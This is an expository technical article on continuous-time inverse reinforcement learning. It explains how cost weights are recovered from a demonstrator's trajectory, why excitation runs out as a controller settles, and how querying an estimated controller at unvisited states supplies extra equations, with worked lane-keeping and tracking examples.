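# Learning a reward from synthetic data: querying an estimated controller away from the observed trajectory

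## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why one trajectory can be too little

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an agent is pursuing from how the agent acts. The observed agent is called the *demonstrator*. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward and searching for behaviour that maximises it. Control theorists call the inverse problem inverse optimal control, and usually describe the agent as minimising a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (Kamalapurkar, 2018) traces the problem to a 1964 paper by R. E. Kalman.

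Someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can skip the reward and fit a direct map from situations to actions, which is called behavioural cloning. But this map is good only where it has learned the right actions, while a reward can carry over to new circumstances. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a four-legged robot. Engineers used expert demonstrations to recover a cost for placing its feet, and the robot could then plan its steps on different terrain.

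Some applications need to infer the reward quickly. Kamalapurkar describes a fleet of unmanned air vehicles in which human operators steer a few and the others must work out in real time that the task has changed. The observer has only one demonstration, still in progress, and it may be short or repetitive. One remedy is to estimate the demonstrator's controller first, query the estimate at states the demonstrator never visited, and fit the reward to the actions it returns. A small numerical example shows why such an indirect procedure can be necessary.

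### A vehicle returning to its lane

Suppose a gust has pushed a vehicle sideways and its driver steers it back. The *state* is the information needed to predict the vehicle's motion, here its offset $x_1$ from the centre of the lane and its sideways speed $x_2$. The *action* $u$ is the steering correction. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes, given the current state and action. The *controller*, called a *policy* in machine learning, is the rule that gives an action for each state.

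The numbers below come from a simulated problem in Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*. Their agent follows a moving reference, and the state is its distance and relative speed from that reference, so this is not a physical model of a car, but it has the right shape:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + u .$$

The agent minimises the total cost

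$$\int_0^\infty \left(q_1 x_1^2 + q_2 x_2^2 + r u^2\right) dt, \qquad q_1 = q_2 = 1,\; r = 10 .$$

The cost function penalises offset, sideways drift and steering, with steering weighted ten times as heavily per squared unit, so the best controller, $u = -0.092\,x_1 - 0.230\,x_2$, steers gently. The *value function* $V(x)$ is the cost still to come from state $x$ if the agent acts optimally. Here it is $V = v_1x_1^2 + v_2x_2^2 + v_3x_1x_2$ with $v_1 = 1.82$, $v_2 = 2.30$ and $v_3 = 1.83$. A vehicle that starts one unit off centre with no sideways drift will therefore incur a cost of 1.82 before it settles.

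An IRL method sees $x$ and $u$ over time, knows or estimates the dynamics, and has to recover $q_1$, $q_2$ and $r$. It can do so because optimal behaviour obeys an accounting identity, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, according to which the cost still to come falls at exactly the rate at which the agent incurs it:

$$\dot V + q_1 x_1^2 + q_2 x_2^2 + r u^2 = 0 .$$

Optimal steering must also balance the marginal cost of turning the wheel against the marginal saving in future cost, which for this vehicle gives

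$$-2ru = 2v_2x_2 + v_3x_1 .$$

A control engineer normally starts from the weights and solves for the controller. Kamalapurkar and his co-authors use the same equations in reverse: they insert the observed states and actions, compute $\dot V$ from the dynamics, and treat the six coefficients $v_1, v_2, v_3, q_1, q_2, r$ as the unknowns. The *inverse Bellman error* of a candidate set of coefficients is the amount by which it violates the accounting identity.

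Both equations are linear in the unknowns and have no constant term, so any multiple of a solution is also a solution. Weights of $(1, 1, 10)$ and $(2, 2, 20)$ produce the same steering at every state, because the value function and the steering cost both double and the factor cancels, so more data cannot distinguish them. Setting all the unknowns to zero also satisfies the equations. Kamalapurkar interprets this solution as a cost that is identically zero, which makes every policy optimal.

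The usual remedy is to fix one weight in advance and estimate the others relative to it. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems*, treat an action weight as known, as Kamalapurkar had done earlier. An action weight is a sensible choice because in these problems it must be positive, while a state weight may be zero. In their test problem the true cost is $x_2^2 + u^2$, with no penalty on $x_1$, so fixing the weight on $x_1$ at one would have introduced an error. The resulting estimates are ratios, for example that a driver's weight on steering is ten times the weight on being off centre. Richer families of costs have ambiguities that fixing the scale does not remove, including the simultaneous changes to running and terminal cost that *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*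 (2026) describes for systems with fewer actions than states.

### How a successful regulator runs out of information

With $r$ fixed, five unknowns remain in the lane example. Each observed moment supplies two equations, so in exact arithmetic with known dynamics, three moments are enough if the ratio of offset to sideways speed is different at each. If the observer later sees the vehicle at half the offset and half the sideways speed, the steering is also halved, and the new equations are the old ones multiplied by a constant.

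*Excitation* is enough variety in the data to determine every unknown weight in a regression. To test for it, one stacks the coefficients of all the equations as the rows of a matrix $\Sigma$ and requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma^T\Sigma$ to stay above a fixed positive number. Self, Abudia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based inverse reinforcement learning for deterministic systems*, call a data set that passes this test full rank. When the eigenvalue is small, some combination of weights hardly affects the equations, so a slight error in the data can cause a large error in the estimate of that combination. In their analysis, a larger eigenvalue gives faster convergence and a tighter bound on the final error.

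An online estimator that uses only the current observation needs *persistent* excitation, which means the data must keep varying. An estimator with a *history stack*, a stored set of data points that it keeps using in its regression, can work with less variation. Self, Abudia and colleagues therefore call a signal finitely informative if data from some finite set of times give a full-rank stack, and persistently informative if such a set exists however late collection starts. Researchers who work with random systems express the requirement as coverage. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) requires the recorded trajectories to cover every state that has non-negligible probability under the expert's policy.

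A good controller removes the variety from the observations. The published dynamics and controller imply that the vehicle's deviation shrinks by a factor of about 38 every ten seconds. The terms of the accounting identity are squares and products of the state, so they shrink by a factor of nearly 1,500 over the same time and are some two million times smaller after twenty seconds. From then on, each new observation is essentially zero error and zero action. Both equations reduce to $0 = 0$, which every candidate cost satisfies, so watching for longer reveals nothing more about the driver's priorities.

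A history stack can keep data from the first seconds, which are informative because the vehicle is still far from the centre. But the observer often has to learn the dynamics at the same time, and the stored equations depend on its estimate of them, which is worst in those seconds. By the time the estimate has improved and the algorithm replaces the stale entries, the vehicle is back in its lane and the new data are less informative.

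Self, Mahmud and colleagues reproduced this failure in simulation. They ran their estimator on the two-state problem with unknown dynamics, filling a stack of fifty data points from the observed trajectory alone. The reward and value estimates hardly moved and did not converge. The authors attribute this to the purge, after which the tracking error and the control signal were both at or near zero. They simulated only one system and left measurement noise to future work. They also did not test whether an observer who measures the full state could keep the early data usable by storing the raw pairs of state and action and recomputing their equations whenever the model improves. The simulation therefore shows that one reasonable way of storing data fails when the demonstrator settles before the observer has learned its dynamics, but not that the trajectory contained too little information to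 begin with.

Some trajectories contain too little information to infer the reward. A vehicle that starts almost centred reveals little about it, and a demonstrator can keep to such a narrow set of states that several reward weights cannot be separated, however carefully the data are stored. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the finite informativity that earlier methods require is attainable only in certain systems.

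One trajectory can be enough if a disturbance keeps acting on the demonstrator. In Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020), *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, the observer and the demonstrator operate side by side and are subject to the same disturbance, as two vehicles in the same crosswind might be. The observer estimates the disturbance from its own motion and uses the estimate to learn the demonstrator's dynamics. That paper treats the disturbance mainly as a nuisance that makes the demonstration suboptimal, but Self, Mahmud and colleagues later credit it with supplying the excitation. Without the disturbance, the method would need another source of excitation.

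### Where an off-trajectory action can come from

The accounting identity holds at every state, including those the vehicle never passes through. Suppose nobody has seen the vehicle at offset 0.8 with sideways speed −0.5. If the observer learns that the optimal action there is about 0.041, it can write down the same two equations as if it had watched the vehicle in that state. An *off-trajectory pair* is a state in which nobody observed the demonstrator, together with an action assigned to it. The action has to be the optimal one for that state. The observer also needs a model of the dynamics to predict what the vehicle would do next, because no motion was recorded from that state.

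The observer can choose the state freely but also needs the demonstrator's action at that state. There are three ways to get it. The observer can compute it from the demonstrator's control law if that law is known, ask the demonstrator, or estimate the law and query the estimate.

The classical textbook assumption is that the control law is known. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms, two of which deal with the case where the entire policy is known. This assumption is reasonable when the question is which rewards could explain a given policy, but it leaves out much of the difficulty faced by an observer watching somebody else's vehicle.

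Kamalapurkar's 2018 method queries the demonstrator. It handles linear systems and estimates the agent's velocity and unknown dynamics from measurements of position and control. The test system has four state variables and two inputs. Its true state weights are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its true action weights are 20 and 10, with the 20 taken as known. At each time step, the simulation draws a random state, obtains the optimal action for it from the observed agent, and uses this pair together with the observed ones. In the algorithm description, a queried pair enters the history stack only if it improves the conditioning of the regression. The estimated cost weights converged to the true ones. However, the queries in this simulation returned exact optimal actions, and one could not expect that precision from a human operator asked how hard they would steer in a situation they are not in.

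Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar extended the approach to nonlinear systems in a 2018 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2019. They too describe sending a randomly selected state to the demonstrator and storing the reply if it helps, but as an option, and their account of the simulation mentions only observed trajectories and a prerecorded history stack. When Self, Mahmud and colleagues reviewed both methods in 2020, they wrote that the off-trajectory pairs in each depend on assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's feedback law or can query the demonstrator. That summary fits Kamalapurkar's simulation closely but the nonlinear paper more loosely, because the nonlinear method does not always depend on querying.

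Either way, the assumption excludes some of the cases that motivated the work. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar list detecting subterfuge among the uses of IRL, but an agent hiding its aims will not answer questions about them. An agent that has left or has no way to reply can't answer them either.

The 2020 paper removed the assumption by estimating the control law from the observed states and actions and querying the estimate in the demonstrator's place. It claims an advantage only where the law takes less data to estimate than the reward does. In the lane example, the law consists of two numbers, 0.092 and 0.230, which two moments with different ratios of offset to speed determine, while the cost and value weights together needed three. Estimating the law still requires excitation, but less in this case. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*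 (2025) works from a single trajectory and explicitly requires that trajectory to be rich enough to identify the expert's linear feedback law uniquely.

For less simple controllers, an observer can match the law along the observed path without knowing it elsewhere. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026), a study of large populations of interacting agents, defines the two tasks separately. A control is locally identifiable if one can recover it for the starting conditions under consideration, and globally identifiable if one can recover it for every starting condition. An off-trajectory query requires global identifiability, but far from the data an observer may lack the local information needed to recover the control.

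When an estimated controller replaces the demonstrator, the added pairs may not provide any new information, because the observer computes all of them from the same record that contained too little information to determine the reward. A separate question is how large an error in the reward results from a given error in the controller, since the regression treats the estimate's inexact responses as optimal, just as the demonstrator's are assumed to be.

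Whether the error also grows over time depends on how one uses the estimate. A *pointwise query* takes one state, returns one action and stops. A *rollout* feeds that action into the dynamics, moves to the resulting state and queries again, so an early mistake affects where all later queries are made. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) names such compounding errors as one way a reconstructed policy ends up at states unlike those in its data.

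## How the estimated controller supplies the data

In their 2020 paper, Self and colleagues run three estimators at once while the demonstrator is still moving. One learns the unknown constants in the dynamics, another fits a controller to the observed states and actions, and the third infers the reward. The observer picks states for the reward estimator, the fitted controller supplies the actions, and the estimated dynamics supply the motion that would follow. The reward estimator does not use the observed state-action pairs.

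### The equations for a general system

The lane example had linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The method also covers nonlinear systems, provided they are *control-affine*. At any given state, the rate of change must be a fixed part plus a part proportional to the action:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u .$$

The observer knows some of $f$ and $g$ in advance and writes the rest as a weighted sum of known functions, with unknown constant weights $\theta$. For the vehicle, the observer knows that $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and has to estimate the three constants in the equation for $\dot x_2$.

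The demonstrator minimises the integral of $Q(x) + u^TRu$, where $R$ is a diagonal matrix of positive action weights. The observer chooses a list of known functions of the state, called *features*, and writes the state cost as $Q(x) = W_Q^T\sigma_Q(x)$ and the value function as $V(x) = W_V^T\sigma_V(x)$. The vehicle's cost features are $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and its value features are $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. If the true functions are not exact combinations of the chosen features, the remainder acts as an error in every equation.

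The inverse Bellman error of the previous section then takes the general form

$$\delta = W_V^{T}\,\nabla\sigma_V(x)\,\bigl(\hat f(x)+\hat g(x)u\bigr) + W_Q^{T}\sigma_Q(x) + W_R^{T}\psi(u),$$

where $\psi(u) = (u_1^2,\dots,u_m^2)$ lists the squared controls, $W_R$ lists the diagonal entries of $R$, and the hats mark functions computed with the current estimate of $\theta$. Once the observer has inserted a state and an action, everything except the three weight vectors is a number, so $\delta$ is linear in the weights. Kamalapurkar defined this error for linear dynamics, and Self and colleagues carried it over to nonlinear dynamics later in 2018.

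The second equation comes from the formula for the optimal control. Because the cost is quadratic in the action and the dynamics are affine in it, the best action at each state has a closed form, $u^* = -\tfrac12 R^{-1}g(x)^T\nabla V(x)^T$. Multiplying by $-2R$ gives

$$-2Ru = \hat g(x)^T\,\nabla\sigma_V(x)^T\,W_V ,$$

which is also linear in the weights. A demonstrator with $m$ controls therefore supplies $1+m$ equations at each state. As in the lane example, the observer fixes one action weight, here $r_1$, and moves the terms that contain it to the other side.

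### Fitting the controller

The observer represents the controller as

$$u^*(x) = -W_u^{T}\varphi(x) + \varepsilon_u(x),$$

where $\varphi$ is another list of known features, $W_u$ holds the unknown weights and $\varepsilon_u$ is whatever the features cannot reproduce. For the vehicle, $\varphi(x) = (x_1, x_2)$ and $W_u = (0.092,\ 0.230)$. The 2020 paper uses the symbol $\sigma_u$ both for $\varphi$, which is a function of the state, and for $\psi$, which is a function of the action. Its authors also call the representation a neural network, but the features are fixed and the algorithm adjusts only the weights on them, so fitting the controller is a linear regression.

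The observer stores $M$ observed pairs in a history stack, with the features of each state as a row of a matrix $\Phi$ and the matching action as a row of a matrix $U$. If the features are exact, the right weights satisfy $U = -\Phi W_u$. The estimate moves towards them under a recursive least-squares law:

$$\dot{\hat W}_u = \alpha_u\Gamma_u\Phi^T\bigl(-U-\Phi\hat W_u\bigr), \qquad \dot\Gamma_u = \beta_u\Gamma_u - \alpha_u\Gamma_u\Phi^T\Phi\,\Gamma_u .$$

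The bracketed term in the first law is the mismatch between the recorded actions and the actions that the current weights predict. The matrix $\Gamma_u$ sets how strongly the estimate responds to that mismatch, and the second law makes it large in directions about which the stack contains little information. The constant $\alpha_u$ is a gain and $\beta_u$ is a forgetting factor. When the stack is full rank and has stopped changing, the two laws together imply that the estimate approaches the ordinary least-squares fit exponentially, at rate $\beta_u$. When the stack contains only zeros, the estimate does not change but $\Gamma_u$ grows exponentially, so the estimate would respond too strongly to any noise that later entered the stack.

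This regression does not use the estimated dynamics, so a pair recorded in the first second is as good as one recorded later, as long as the observer measures the state accurately. The same is not true of the reward equations, because each one contains the observer's estimate of $\theta$ at the time it was written. Self and colleagues therefore note that the controller can be estimated independently of the uncertainty in the model.

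### Turning a query into equations

At time $t_i$ the observer chooses any state $x_i$ and computes

$$\hat u_i = -\hat W_u(t_i)^{T}\varphi(x_i).$$

The minus sign follows from the definition of $W_u$. The 2020 paper omits it from the printed query formula, and the 2022 version restores it.

The observer then inserts $x_i$, $\hat u_i$ and the current model into the two equations. Take the state from the previous section, an offset of 0.8 with a sideways speed of −0.5, and suppose that the estimates of the controller and the dynamics are already accurate. The controller returns 0.041. The model predicts that the offset will change at a rate of −0.5 and the sideways speed at about −0.109. With $r = 10$, the accounting identity becomes

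$$-0.80\,v_1 + 0.11\,v_2 + 0.16\,v_3 + 0.64\,q_1 + 0.25\,q_2 = -0.017 ,$$

and the equation for the optimal control becomes

$$-1.00\,v_2 + 0.80\,v_3 = -0.83 .$$

The true weights satisfy both equations up to rounding. A query at a different ratio of offset to speed adds two more equations for the same five unknowns.

Stacking the equations from $N$ queries gives a matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of coefficients and a vector $\hat b$ of the terms that contain the known weight $r_1$. The reward estimator then uses the same kind of law as the controller estimator:

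$$\dot{\hat W} = \alpha\Gamma\hat\Sigma^T\bigl(-\hat\Sigma\hat W-\hat b\bigr), \qquad \dot\Gamma = \beta\Gamma - \alpha\Gamma\hat\Sigma^T\hat\Sigma\,\Gamma ,$$

where $\hat W$ contains the value weights, the state-cost weights and any action weights other than $r_1$. The accompanying theorem guarantees that the error in $\hat W$ eventually stays within a bound, provided that the stack remains full rank.

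### Replacing pairs computed from early estimates

Each stored equation contains the observer's estimates of the controller and the model at the time, so the algorithm has to discard old equations as the estimates improve. The authors call this *purging*.

In their 2018 method, Self and colleagues tested the estimated model to decide when to purge the stack. They integrated the estimated dynamics over a short window and compared the predicted change in velocity with the measured change. They emptied the stack and began refilling it when the discrepancy was smaller than it had been for any point in the stack and the stack was well enough conditioned. They also suggested a simpler rule that purges after a fixed time, since the model's error shrinks steadily. The weight estimate kept its previous value until the stack had refilled.

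The 2020 method keeps two stacks of equations. The reward estimator uses the main stack while new equations collect in a *transient* one. Once the transient stack is full and a minimum *dwell time* has passed since the last swap, its contents replace those of the main stack, so the estimator always has a full set of equations. Self and colleagues also need the dwell time for their proof in the longer version of the paper, because the weight error must have time to shrink between swaps.

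An observer that relies on the trajectory loses information at each purge if the demonstrator has settled by then. This is how the run without queries in the previous section failed. With queries, the observer can draw replacement states from the same region as before. The new stack is then about as varied as the old one, and its equations use better estimates.

### The 2020 simulation

The simulated agent follows a moving reference that obeys $\dot x_{d1} = x_{d2}$ and $\dot x_{d2} = -2x_{d1}$, so the reference oscillates forever. To stay on it, the agent needs a control $u_d = -1.5\,x_{d1} + 0.5\,x_{d2}$ that never dies out, and a cost on the whole control would add up to infinity. The cost therefore penalises only the tracking error $e = x - x_d$ and the extra control $\mu = u - u_d$. These correspond to the state and the steering correction in the lane example, which has the same weights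 and gains.

Both stacks held 50 points, and the simulation advanced in steps of 0.005 seconds. The forgetting factor was 2 for the controller and 0.5 for the reward. The tracking error was close to zero after about 15 seconds.

In the run with queries, the observer drew tracking errors at random from the square in which both components lie between −1 and 1. It evaluated the estimated controller at each error to get the extra control and stored the resulting pairs. The reward and value weights converged to their true values even though the agent's own tracking error had already vanished. Self and colleagues attribute the difference from the run without queries to the nonzero states and controls that the queries supply.

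This is a single noise-free simulation of a linear system, for which a two-feature controller is exact. It shows that queries can overcome the effects of this estimator's purging, but not that they were necessary.

### When the observer cannot measure the whole state

An observer may see a vehicle's position but not its velocity. The abstract of the Oklahoma State University dissertation *On model-based online inverse reinforcement learning* lists such partial measurements, sparse data, and suboptimal demonstrations among the field's inherent difficulties. Self and colleagues deal with partial measurements and sparse data in one method in their 2022 *Automatica* paper.

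The observer now receives an output $y = h(x,u)$ in place of the state. A *state observer*, an algorithm that reconstructs the full state from outputs and controls, runs alongside the estimator of the dynamics. The paper assumes that this algorithm's errors shrink to within fixed bounds, and it uses existing designs in the simulations rather than developing a new one. The new version also allows $R$ to be any symmetric positive definite matrix, so the cost may include products of different controls.

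The method has two variants. The direct one builds the reward equations from estimated states and observed controls. The *feedback-driven* one fits a controller and queries it, as in the 2020 work. Because the controller regression now contains estimated states, its early entries become outdated too, so the observer also has to purge that stack.

They also changed how the algorithm selects data. The 2018 algorithm accepted a new point if it sufficiently lowered the *condition number* of $\hat\Sigma^T\hat\Sigma$, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The 2022 algorithm uses only the smallest eigenvalue. When the stack is full, it tries the new point in each of the $N$ positions and keeps the replacement that raises this eigenvalue most, if the rise is large enough. The two criteria can give different results when the demonstrator is settling, because multiplying every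 equation by the same small number leaves the condition number unchanged but reduces the smallest eigenvalue, which governs how fast the weights converge.

A transient stack must now also be informative enough before it takes over. The algorithm permits the swap only if the smallest eigenvalue exceeds a set fraction of the highest value it has reached so far. With observed data alone, this can keep a newer stack full of near-zero points from replacing an informative one. But if the trajectory is informative only at the start, the stack eventually stops changing, and the errors that the state and parameter estimates had at that moment remain in the equations permanently. The observer can always query more states, so it can keep replacing old equations for as long as its estimates improve.

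#### A nonlinear system observed directly

The first experiment in the 2022 paper tests the direct variant on a nonlinear system that the group had already used in 2018:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \theta_1x_1\Bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{2}+\tan^{-1}(5x_1)\Bigr) + \frac{\theta_2x_1^2}{1+25x_1^2} + \theta_3x_2 + 3u ,$$

with unknown constants $\theta = (-1,\,-2.5,\,4)$. The agent minimises the integral of $x_2^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller is simply $u = -3x_2$, and the value function is $x_1^2\bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{2}+\tan^{-1}(5x_1)\bigr) + x_2^2$.

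An agent that followed this controller alone would not have supplied enough variety, so the authors added a known signal to its control:

$$9\cos 3t + 6\cos 2t + 3\cos t + 15\cos 5t .$$

The observer used a stack of 150 points, with at least 0.1 seconds between purges. The estimates of the state and the dynamics converged, as did the two state-cost weights and the three value weights. This shows that the equations can recover a cost from partial measurements of a nonlinear system when the data are rich. Excitation was easy here, though, because the demonstrator added a large known signal to its actions, which few observers can arrange.

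#### A tracking problem with queries

The second experiment uses the same linear dynamics and reference as in 2020, but with a different cost and partial measurements. The table compares the two simulations that use queries.

| | 2020 simulation | 2022 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Full state | Output only |
| Unknown constants in the dynamics | 3 | 2 |
| True state weights | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 3 |
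| Action weight, known to the observer | 10 | 50 |
| True value weights $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | 1.82, 2.30, 1.83 | 3.00, 4.71, 2.15 |
| True controller gains | 0.092 and 0.230 | 0.0215 and 0.0942 |
| Points in the controller stack | 50 | 40 |
| Points in the reward stack | 50 | 10 |
| Range of each queried error component | −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 |
| Tracking error near zero | After about 15 s | Within 20 s |

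The observer measures the total control $u$, but the cost depends on $\mu$. To recover $\mu$, the observer must either estimate the steady control, which depends on the dynamics, and subtract it from $u$, or fit the steady control and $\mu$ together. The 2022 controller regression takes the estimated state and the known reference as joint inputs. Purges were at least one second apart for the reward and 0.1 seconds apart for the controller.

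The direct variant produced large errors in the reward and value weights. Self and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of information in the recorded data, an explanation they call heuristic. With the feedback-driven variant, the errors in the controller weights went to zero, followed by those in the reward and value weights.

The plotted tracking errors stay between −1 and 1, so many of the queried states were well outside the range the observer had seen. This did no harm, because the true controller is linear everywhere and the observer had assumed a linear one. Neither paper tests queries on a nonlinear system, although the method covers such systems, so neither shows what happens when the controller's features are only approximately right. The 2022 paper also adds no measurement noise.

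### Estimating the weights in two stages

All of these versions estimate the value and cost weights together and require the combined equations to have full rank. For some families of costs, no data can meet this requirement. Suppose the vehicle's cost may also include a term $q_3x_1x_2$, which makes six unknowns with $r$ fixed. The equation for the optimal control holds at every state if the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, which gives two conditions. The accounting identity adds three, one each for $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$. The observer therefore has five independent equations for six unknowns, however many states it collects or queries.

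Self and colleagues acknowledge in 2022 that the full-rank condition limits their guarantees to problems with a unique solution up to scale. In their numerical trials on other problems, the method converged to different costs from different starting guesses, but all of these costs produced the same controller. They call such costs *equivalent*. Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already recast the linear-quadratic problem as state estimation, with an observer that reuses earlier state estimates through history stacks. *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work from the same line of research, selects data for that observer so that the weights converge to an equivalent solution. It keeps two stacks, as in the methods above, but goes back to the condition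 number as the criterion for replacing a point.

Hamed Jabbari Asl and Eiji Uchibe estimate the unknowns in two steps in their 2025 preprint, *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*. They first use the observed policy to estimate the action weights $R$ and the value weights $W_V$, then use the optimality equation to estimate the state cost $Q$. The 2026 journal version in *ISA Transactions* adds A. V. Le as an author.

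The procedure requires a *learner*, a second system with the same dynamics as the demonstrator. The learner starts with a guessed cost and finds the optimal controller for it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm then picks a recorded state of the demonstrator at random and computes the action the learner's controller would take there. It adjusts $R$ and $W_V$ by a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between this action and the demonstrator's recorded action, and repeats this at other recorded states until the two controllers agree. If there is only one control, $R$ can keep its guessed value.

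Once $R$ and $W_V$ have settled, the accounting identity contains only the state-cost weights as unknowns. Asl and Uchibe integrate it over a short interval $T$,

$$V(x(t)) - V(x(t-T)) + \int_{t-T}^{t}\bigl(Q(x)+u^TRu\bigr)\,d\tau = 0 ,$$

which removes the need for a model of $\dot x$, and solve for $W_Q$ by least squares. If the resulting $Q$ is negative for some states, the algorithm starts again from a new guess. When the observer already knows how the control enters the dynamics, it can do without the learner altogether and work from the demonstrator's trajectory alone.

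The two-stage method covers more families of costs, but the cost it returns may differ from the demonstrator's by more than a scale factor. In the first simulation, the true cost was $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + u^2$ for a nonlinear system with one control. The algorithm kept its guess of 0.8 for the action weight and returned a state cost of about

$$0.53\,x_1^2 + 0.27\,x_1x_2 + 0.80\,x_2^2 .$$

The true cost, rescaled to the same action weight, has a state part of $0.8\,x_1^2 + 0.8\,x_2^2$. The recovered cost differs from this but still reproduced the demonstrator's controller gains to within 0.001. The difference comes from the initial guess for the value function's weight on $x_1^2$. This weight has no effect on the control in this system, so matching the controller leaves it near its starting value of 0.27, whereas the rescaled true value is 0.4. The second stage then fits the state cost to this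 wrong weight. The error doesn't matter for reproducing the behaviour, but it misleads an observer who wants to know how heavily the demonstrator weights $x_1$.

Asl and Uchibe also tested the method on the rotation of a simulated quadrotor, with six state variables, three controls and a cost that includes products of angles and angular speeds. The controller computed from the recovered cost had gains within 0.01 of the true ones. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, the method recovered a cost whose optimal controller approached the demonstrator's.

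Their method still needs informative data. They guarantee that the second regression will have full rank given enough data, but concede that its errors can be large when the state stays close to zero or the cost has many features. In their simulations, they stop taking points from the trajectory once its amplitude falls below a threshold. They also propose a remedy that resembles querying. The learner runs the controller it has matched to the demonstrator's and adds a probing signal to the actions, which drives the system through states the demonstrator never visited. Extra terms in the integrated identity account for the probing. This scheme measures motion at off-trajectory states on a real system, whereas the 2020 method relies on a model, but it requires a suitable system that the observer is allowed to disturb.

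Asl and Uchibe's comparison with the 2022 method includes noise, which the earlier papers left out. They used a linear system with two states and one control, added random errors of up to 3 per cent to the demonstrator's states and control, and overstated the effect of the control on the dynamics by up to 10 per cent. The two methods were about equally sensitive to these errors. Asl and Uchibe do not say whether they ran the 2022 method with queries, and they scored the controller computed from the recovered cost, not the cost itself. Because the noise was a percentage of each signal, it shrank as the demonstrator settled, whereas a sensor error of constant size would have exceeded the signal in the later data.

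## What the synthetic pairs add, and what they cannot

In the 2020 simulation, the observer watched the same demonstrator in both runs but recovered the reward only in the run with queries. The observer chooses which state to query, and everything else in the query's equations comes from the fitted controller and the estimated dynamics. The observer fitted both to the states and actions it had recorded, so the demonstrator influences the equations only through that record.

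Suppose two drivers have different priorities but move and steer identically while the observer is watching. The observer fits the same controller to both, gets the same outputs from it, and infers the same reward, however many states it queries. At least one of those inferences is wrong. Self and colleagues describe querying as a way to create additional data, but it adds only equations, not new observations of the demonstrator.

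Queries can therefore increase excitation without changing the information in the record. Excitation is a property of the equations in a regression. A record contains information about a weight if a different value of that weight would have produced a different record.

Synthetic pairs can still help, because the reward regression does not use everything the observer believes. Each observed moment imposes the optimality equations at only one state. In the lane example, two moments leave a line of candidate weights but are enough to determine the driver's two gains. Only one candidate on that line satisfies the accounting identity everywhere under those gains, and a query at a third ratio of offset to sideways speed identifies it. This relies on the assumption that the driver steers by the same linear rule in unobserved states.

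### Where the excitation condition goes

Self and colleagues state full-rank conditions for the reward stack and the controller stack. Queries make the reward condition easy to meet, but the controller condition requires observed pairs. Copying queried pairs into the controller stack would raise its smallest eigenvalue without improving the fit, because every queried action exactly matches the estimate that produced it.

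An estimator can fit the recorded data perfectly with the wrong gains. As in the simulation, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the offset and sideways speed, and let $\mu = -(k_1e_1 + k_2e_2)$ be the steering correction. Suppose the observer has recorded only moments at which $e_2 = -0.5\,e_1$. The true gains, 0.092 and 0.230, then give $\mu = 0.0235\,e_1$, as does any other pair with $k_1 - 0.5\,k_2 = -0.0235$. Of these pairs, a least-squares estimator that starts from zero and is equally sensitive in all directions settles on $k_1 = -0.019$ and $k_2 = 0.009$.

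The observer can now query the whole square of states and obtain a full-rank reward stack. However, the regression converges to $q_1 = -0.18$ and $q_2 = 0.47$, when the true weights are both 1. This estimate implies that the driver slightly prefers to be off centre. The smallest eigenvalue of the reward stack doesn't reveal the error, because it is well above zero. The observer should instead monitor the smallest eigenvalue of the controller stack, which is zero here.

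The condition for recovering the controller is often easier to meet than the condition for recovering the reward. Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar treat the two separately for linear systems in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With $n$ state variables, $n$ linearly independent states determine the feedback matrix. To guarantee that the recovered cost satisfies the optimality equation everywhere, they also require the products $xx^T$ to span all symmetric matrices, which takes at least $n(n+1)/2$ states. These minimums are 2 and 3 states for the vehicle, and 6 and 21 for a system with six state variables. Town and colleagues say they do not know how restrictive the second requirement is, but an observer who has fitted a linear controller can meet it by querying that controller at more states.

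### The reward as a formula in the gains

For the 2020 example, one can solve the reward problem by hand. With $r = 10$, the equation for the optimal control is $-20\mu = v_3e_1 + 2v_2e_2$. It has to hold at every state, so

$$v_3 = 20\,k_1, \qquad v_2 = 10\,k_2 .$$

Inserting these into the accounting identity leaves terms in $e_1^2$, $e_2^2$ and $e_1e_2$. Each coefficient has to vanish separately, which gives

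$$q_1 = 10k_1 + 10k_1^2, \qquad q_2 = 10k_2 + 10k_2^2 - 20k_1, \qquad v_1 = 5k_1 + 5k_2 + 10k_1k_2 .$$

With the gains to four decimals, 0.0916 and 0.2302, the formulas give $q_1 = q_2 = 1.00$ and $v_1 = 1.82$, as they should. With 50 in place of 10, 100 in place of 20, and the gains from the 2022 simulation, the first two formulas give that simulation's weights of 1.1 and 3.

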